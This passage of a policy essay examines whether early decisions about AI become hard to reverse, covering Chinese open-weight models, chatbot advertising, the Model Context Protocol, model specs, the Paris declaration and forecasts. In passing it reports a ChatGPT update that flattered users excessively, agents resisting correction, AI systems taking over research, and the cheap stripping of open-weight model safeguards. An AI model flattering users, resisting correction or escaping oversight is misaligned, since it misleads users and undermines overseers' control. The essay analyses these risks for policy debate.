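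The companies the committees investigated provide some of the best evidence so far on what switching costs. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the details:

| Company | Use of Chinese models | Evidence on switching or dependence |
|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | 25 model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run | Six months to replace one model inside a larger system; almost no time for most other uses |
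| Airbnb | Alibaba's Qwen, for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts | No contract with a Chinese developer and no payments to one |
| Anysphere | A Moonshot model as the base for Composer 2, its main coding model | An outside developer, not the company, revealed the connection |

DoorDash's estimates suggest that it is locked in to its suppliers in only a few parts of its business. But the company was answering a committee that disapproved of those suppliers, so it had a reason to make leaving them sound easy. Anysphere probably depends more on its supplier, because changing base models would mean repeating at least some of the training that turned Moonshot's model into its own product.

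Publishing a model's weights is close to irreversible because no one can recall the copies, and the committees say that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip out a model's safeguards. China's government can still limit what its companies release next. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect it to let basic models circulate freely, review the most advanced ones and keep the most sensitive in China. American companies could keep using the versions they already have, but these would fall behind newer models.

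The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. They also propose an ingredients list for AI products, so that buyers can see which models they contain. This would address the problem Anysphere's case exposed, and it would be much easier to introduce while companies still remember which models they built on.

### Advertising, personal histories and connections between programs

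Companies have already made different choices about advertising in AI assistants. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for Americans on its free and cheapest paid plans. It labels them, keeps them separate from the answers and promises that they do not affect what the model writes. Anthropic announced the same month that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of advertisements. Since December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram.

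Any of these companies could change its policy in a day. Unlike third-party cookies, OpenAI's advertisements at first supported few outside businesses, so removing them would still have mainly affected OpenAI's own revenue.

A user can switch assistants in a few minutes, but the new one starts without the old one's record of the user's work and preferences. Users can already move some of that record. ChatGPT users have been able to download their conversations since 2023, and in March 2026 Anthropic and Google introduced ways to import what a rival's assistant had stored about a user. European law gives people the right to take the data they have provided with them, but probably not what a company has inferred about them.

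Users' attachment to a particular model can also slow change. When OpenAI replaced its older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected to losing GPT-4o that the company restored it for paying customers within days. The protest delayed the model's removal from ChatGPT by about six months, until the following February, when only a small share of customers still used it.

A technical standard for AI agents has spread faster than any of these policies. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with other software, such as a calendar or a database. Without a shared standard, 10 assistants and 200 services would need 2,000 separate connectors, one for each pair. With one they need 210, because each program only has to support the standard. Anthropic released such a standard, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024. It works in three steps:

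1. A service sends the assistant's software a list of the actions it offers, with a description of each.
2. The model chooses an action and supplies the details, such as a date for a meeting.
3. The service carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to decide what to do next.

OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft soon supported it too. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the non-profit Linux Foundation. As with the internet's protocols, security was added after the first design. The original version had no standard way for a remote service to check what an agent was authorised to do, and a revision added one four months later.

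The protocol had gone through four dated versions by November 2025, so its designers could still change it. Replacing it with a rival would be harder, since each new service that supports it makes it more useful for assistants to support it too. But an assistant can support two standards at once, and a translating program can connect services that use different ones. The protocol therefore looks easier to replace than the internet's 32-bit addresses, although nobody has yet tried to move the whole industry to another standard.

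### Rules for how models should behave

Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. How often they have revised these rules is a rough measure of how settled the rules are.

| Document | First published | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | May 2023 | Complete rewrite in January 2026 |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | May 2024 | Five between February and December 2025 |
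| Microsoft's Humanist AI Code of Conduct | September 2026, as a draft | One planned, to guide development from 2027 |

By the end of 2025 OpenAI had revised its rules about once every four months on average. Counting versions exaggerates the difference between the companies, because several of OpenAI's revisions changed the rules on particular topics, such as how ChatGPT should treat teenagers or users in distress. Anthropic made fewer revisions, but its rewrite replaced a list of short principles, some borrowed from the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service, with a long explanation of the character and values it wants Claude to have.

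The order of priority in OpenAI's Model Spec has barely changed since the first version. OpenAI's own rules come before the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and those instructions come before users' requests. Businesses design their products around this order, so changing it would be far more disruptive than adding a rule on a single topic.

A developer can edit the document in an afternoon, but usually has to train the model again to change its behaviour. Going back to an earlier model is quicker if the company runs it on its own servers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, days after releasing it. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot withdraw copies that other people have downloaded.

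Microsoft's code was still open to comment when it was published, and the company had not yet used it in training. It puts human control above a model's capability and the completion of a task, and it requires models to accept being shut down. All three documents are policies that the companies wrote for themselves and can change without outside approval.

### What the international declarations require

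On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the declaration remained open to new signatories, which may explain the difference. The United States took part in the talks but did not sign. China, Google and Meta were also missing from the early lists.

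The developers' firmest commitment is to mechanisms that can shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This excludes copies of open-weight models on other people's computers, although signatories such as Mistral AI and Hugging Face publish or distribute such models. Developers also promise to disclose known risks, but they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On serious incidents, the signatories recognise the value of sharing information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

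The declaration sets no deadlines, common risk limits or penalties, but it commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Its force therefore depends on what each country has already required. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power. The declaration may still make models easier to compare, because the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

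The American government has so far preferred promises from companies. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September Trump brought together executives who signed an agreement mainly about self-regulation.

At an AI safety summit in Barbados two weeks after the Paris meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. He also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify their risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

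Guterres can propose a framework but cannot require any country to join one. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, which gives governments shared evidence, and a Global Dialogue open to every country, but neither can make binding rules. A treaty could bind only the countries that ratified it, and most of the leading laboratories are in the United States and China.

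## Whether the argument from early choices applies to AI

Guterres's one-year deadline makes sense only if waiting would do harm. People who believe it would often point to the internet. Bommasani and colleagues ended their history of internet security by warning California's government that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely."

### California's argument from the internet

The argument from early choices has three premises: the internet's designers built lasting weaknesses into it early on, people are now making equally durable choices about AI, and lawmakers can already tell which of those choices matter. The spread of web encryption weakens the first premise, since it fixed one of the internet's largest weaknesses about thirty years later.

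On the second premise, Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers can test their systems in isolation and have more control over how people use them than the internet's designers had. They still think the case for acting in advance applies equally. But this greater control should make lock-in less likely, at least where a company keeps its model's weights private. Engineers lacked such control when they tried to lengthen internet addresses, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user in a day.

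Some of their other examples are also hard to reconcile with a closing window. They praise seat belt rules as good regulation, but the US government didn't require seat belts in new cars until 1968, about seventy years after Americans started driving. They also describe how tobacco companies hid evidence that smoking causes cancer. Research had shown the link in the 1950s, but the first American rule, a one-line warning on cigarette packs, came only in 1966. People kept dying during the delay, but the states were still able to force the companies into a settlement worth more than $200 billion in 1998. A harm that grows every year is a good reason to act soon, even if it will still be possible to act later.

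Their recommendations are stronger than their historical argument. They want developers to publish how they build and test their models, and legal protection for employees who report dangers and outsiders who look for faults. They also propose a system for reporting harm after a model is released. They want any threshold that decides which companies a rule covers to be easy to revise, including what it measures. Most of this would help a government find out what is going wrong and change its policy, which is close to what Collingridge recommended. It would be worth doing even if nothing about AI were about to become hard to change.

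### How AI could make decisions last longer

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will soon force governments to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. This argument doesn't depend on the history of the internet.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the amount of research the world can do, which grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI is growing much faster. By their estimates, the computing power used in the largest training runs rises about 4.5-fold each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third, and improvements made after training add another threefold gain. Together these are equivalent to increasing computing power more than thirtyfold every year. If AI systems come to do as much research as all human scientists, total research will start to grow at something like AI's pace.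 MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

Politics would not speed up to match. To illustrate what this could mean, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only a day to decide, the US would probably have taken a much riskier course.

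A hurried decision does lasting damage only if people can't correct it afterwards. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, explain how advanced AI could prevent correction. They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The mechanism has four steps:

1. The founders of an institution write down its goals in detail and store them digitally. With many copies and automatic error correction, the text need never change.
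2. They also store the AI system they trust to interpret those goals. When a new question comes up, the institution can run the original system again and ask it, so the meaning doesn't drift as a constitution's can under later judges.
3. Copies of the system do the institution's work. They don't age or retire, and they check one another for any change in goals.
4. If the institution also has overwhelming economic and military power, no rival or rebellion can remove it.

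Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions, or perhaps trillions, of years. Each step removes something that undid arrangements in the past. Mary I, a Catholic, chartered the Stationers' Company, but a year after her death it was serving a Protestant queen. The company's own members also sold the books they were supposed to suppress. An institution with no successors and no disloyal staff would not have these weaknesses.

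The argument depends on AI systems reliably keeping the goals people give them, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. It also assumes that someone with enough power will want permanence. Finnveden and colleagues mainly show that this kind of lock-in would be feasible, which is a much weaker claim than that it is likely.

Jedlička also objects to a related group of scenarios, in which people gradually lose control of society to AI. These scenarios include feedback that worsens the loss but none that counteracts it, although people have often organised against technologies they disliked. Such resistance could make the path branch or reverse. History supports this objection, but it applies only before the fourth step, because resistance is assumed to fail after that.

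The lock-in would also happen when such AI exists, which may be years away, so today's choices matter only if they affect who holds power then. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some opportunities disappear earlier. Governments and companies are more likely to agree to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead, and slow institutions need to start early. MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave some other problems until better AI can give advice. Their version of the early-choice claim therefore covers only a short list of decisions, such as spreading data centres and the chip supply across democratic countries, and working out a legal framework for digital minds.

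### How much time there is to correct mistakes

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put the horizon of the best public models at about an hour in March 2025, on tasks drawn largely from software work. It found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and probably faster since 2024.

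If the length of software tasks that AI models can handle doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. A law that takes two years to get from first draft to enforcement would then apply to models that can handle tasks 64 times as long as models could when drafting began. This assumes that the trend continues. Also, a longer software task doesn't mean a proportionally larger effect on society.

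Forecasters disagree widely about where the trend leads. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described how AI systems could take over AI research during 2027 and become far more capable than people around the end of that year. Progress speeds up in the scenario because each generation of AI helps build the next. The scenario's authors did not present it as a certainty, and some expected events to take longer.

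The researcher Ege Erdil argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that full automation was more likely to take decades than years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks superintelligent AI researchers could arrive within a year if trends continue, but also might not.

Britain took about 25 years to replace its private telegraph companies, and secure web connections existed for about twenty years before most sites used them. Erdil's forecast would leave time for corrections this slow. If events follow the *AI 2027* scenario, only the quickest corrections would come in time, such as a changed default or Britain's four-year switch from a broadcasting company to the BBC. But many of the slow corrections were slow because nobody was in a hurry, and people who expected a deadline might move faster.

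### Slow adoption as a reason for patience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is more time than the *AI 2027* scenario allows. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development and adoption of products. Faster progress in a laboratory doesn't make a hospital quicker to redesign its staff's work or satisfy its regulators.

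Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, so governments and organisations have many later chances to step in. They also think social effects are harder to predict than technical progress. Most observers did not foresee that flattering chatbots would harm some users, while the election manipulation many had predicted had not materialised. They want policymakers to prepare society to absorb and recover from harm, because trying to predict and prevent every harm would give false comfort.

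If they are right, AI will remain at an early stage of adoption for a long time, and a choice made in 2035 could still count as early. But organisations that are slow to adopt a technology are also slow to correct mistakes. Network operators delayed a correction when they took decades to adopt longer internet addresses, and a hospital that takes ten years to build its work around AI may need as long to undo a mistake.

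Evidence from 2026 supports the economic half of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument better than the half about safety. The journalist Derek Thompson examined their thesis that May in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. According to their reply in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Thompson agreed that AI was changing the labour market slowly. Economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians that November, described the adoption of generative AI as so normal that it was boring. This evidence doesn't settle much, because people who forecast an explosion expect it to start inside AI laboratories, where labour statistics would not yet show it.

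Thompson was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thought they could justify government bans on products. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, but they still argued against bans. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military force, although enriched uranium is very hard to get. They saw no comparable bottleneck for AI and thought that rivals, especially states, could match the leading models within months. They preferred to strengthen society's defences through ordinary lawmaking.

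They have also become more cautious about AI that improves itself. In 2025 they wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI could do this. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that it holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as an example. That is a large exception, since self-improving AI drives the *AI 2027* scenario. Narayanan still denied that any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

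In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will study both self-improvement and the obstacles to adoption. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they also call for "dramatic institutional change". These positions are consistent, because if institutions change slowly, there is good reason to start changing them early. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report.

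### Models that companies replace every few months

Within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models. A company that replaces its models this often has frequent chances to drop a bad default, whereas engineers have spent more than thirty years moving the internet to longer addresses. Most of today's choices about how an assistant behaves therefore look less permanent than the internet's protocols.

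But frequent replacement doesn't guarantee that a default will change. Browser makers also release new versions every few months, yet third-party cookies have survived in the most widely used browsers for about thirty years because websites and advertisers earn money from them. Similarly, if thousands of businesses come to depend on advertisements in chatbots or on how chatbots rank their products, the arrangement will probably survive each new model. Few outside businesses depend on advertising in assistants yet, which is a good argument for settling its rules soon.

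### Early laws that outlive their purpose

Dickinson agrees that early choices can last and concludes that legislators should make as few as possible. One example of a lasting choice is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which prosecutors used against Robert Tappan Morris for the internet worm. Congress wrote it to deal with break-ins at government and financial computers, and in 1996 extended it to almost any machine on the internet. The Act banned people from "exceeding authorized access", and once most office workers had computers, some courts read this to cover breaking an employer's rules. Under that reading, checking private email at work could be a federal crime. The Supreme Court did not reject the reading until 2021, when it ruled six to three in the case of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for personal reasons.

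Dickinson gives two reasons to expect more laws like this. Legislators don't know enough about how people will use a new technology, so they turn guesses into rules. They also get much of their information from the companies they want to regulate. California rushed through a privacy law in 2018 to keep a stricter proposal from going to voters, and lobbyists helped soften the law. It gave people new rights, as Dickinson grants, but small firms bear a disproportionate share of the cost of complying. When Mississippi required social networks to check users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped serving the state.

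The danger is real, but leaving matters to general law means that judges make the early choices, and their rulings can last as long as any statute, as the one in Kenneth Zeran's case has. Congress could also have limited the damage from the computer crime law by giving it an end date, as England's Parliament did with press licensing. Dickinson's objection is strongest against detailed, permanent rules about how a technology must work. It is much weaker against a duty to report accidents, which helps legislators learn what they don't yet know.

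### What follows from the technology and what stays open

People can steer only those effects of a technology that depend on their choices. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) calls an effect structural if it follows from the way the technology works, and contingent if it depends on choices that remain open. Its example of a structural effect is the printing press's ability to make thousands of identical texts. It classes the split in the Catholic Church as contingent, because the split also required translations into everyday languages and princes who protected the reformers.

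The three researchers, who work at Google, apply this to the way people look things up. Suppose a patient wants to know whether two medicines are safe to take together. A search engine returns a list of documents, each with an address and usually an author, and the patient decides which to trust. A language model learns during training which fragments of words tend to follow which others in an enormous body of text, and it builds its answer from those probabilities. It does not look up a particular document, so the answer has no single source to trace.

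Qadri and colleagues therefore consider the loss of the source structural. A company can partly restore the source by having the system fetch documents and then summarise them, so that the patient can open the medicine's official leaflet. But the patient still reads the model's wording first. Adding links to a finished answer would help less, because the answer may not have come from the linked pages.

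Several other things still depend on choices. The company decides whether to fetch documents and whether to quote them exactly. A regulator could require medical assistants to answer only from approved texts, and a hospital can keep its own searchable database. The underlying loss of sources is structural, and the main choice left there is whether to use a model for the task. The early-choice claim can apply to all these decisions, but not to the loss itself.

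The distinction is useful but hard to apply with confidence. Qadri and colleagues admit that they aren't certain whether the obscurity of AI models is structural. It might result partly from companies' decisions not to publish their training data or not to invest more in understanding their models. Their printing example has a similar problem. Adrian Johns found variations within early editions, which suggests that the uniformity of print also depended partly on how people organised the work.

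The art historian Sonja Drimmer objects that the popular history of print is a slogan. Much of what people repeat about the press is wrong or oversimplified, and people can use such a simple story to support almost any policy on AI. Dickinson's article, for instance, says that printers had no Arabic type until the eighteenth century, although Europeans had used it since the early 1500s. The claim that the press caused the Reformation leaves out the city councils, the rivalry between printers and the treaty that set Germany's religious boundaries.

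Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor who has written a history of the age of print, points out that observers in 1480 could not have known what print would become. The popes correctly foresaw heresy, but nobody was thinking about newspapers, which appeared some 125 years later. If AI is at a similar stage, the choices that matter most may concern uses no one has thought of yet, which would make it hard to know which rules must be settled now. At the tenfold speed that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, though, those 125 years would shrink to about twelve.

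### Agents, successors and a handful of firms

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, reviews major upheavals from the invention of writing to the internet and finds that institutions eventually absorbed all of them. But Makrehchi also accepts that AI carries extreme risks, and would treat systems that improve their own training without human oversight as a sign of a real break from this pattern. None of the earlier technologies could do that. AI differs from a press or a network in three ways that affect when people should act.

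Unlike a printing press, an AI agent can carry out a plan by itself. In May 2026 Google said that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, pointed out that the instructions were thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code, but they still saw the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. An agent that resisted correction would be a problem no government has had with a printing press. This supports early action, because the means of shutting agents down need to exist before people rely on them.

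AI's ability to act also makes enforcement easier. England's press licensers struggled to keep up with their reading, but an AI censor could read everything. A government could therefore impose effective controls late, which weakens the idea that control has to come early. These controls would also be harder to escape, so citizens have more reason to put legal limits on surveillance and censorship before a government acquires such tools. Agents could make some helpful corrections easier too, such as rewriting much of the old software that ties a company to an outdated standard, but they couldn't give thousands of independent operators a reason to switch.

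Unlike the QWERTY keyboard, AI can also help to make its successor. Developers already use models to write code and produce training material for new ones. A hidden flaw in one model could pass to the next, much as each draw from the urn makes the same colour more likely. If models take over most of the research, people will also have less time to notice such flaws. Both effects strengthen the case for acting early, above all on how developers test the models they use to build others. Developers can still correct a flaw with each new generation, but only if someone finds it.

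Finally, a few firms build the most advanced models. Lock-in is less likely where one of them can make a change alone, as ARPA did when it switched its whole network to new protocols in a day. A government also has only a few companies to deal with, whereas the emperor who banned Luther's books had to rely on dozens of cities to enforce the ban. But concentration makes reversal harder when the firms profit from the way things are. Western Union's lobbyists kept the American telegraph private, and today's AI companies have far more money to spend on lobbying.

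The advantage of having few firms to regulate may not last, whatever happens to those firms' profits. Kapoor and Narayanan may be right that others can match the leading models within months, and several Chinese companies already let anyone download their models. A government that could enforce a safety rule today through a handful of developers might later have to enforce it on everyone who runs a copy of a model.
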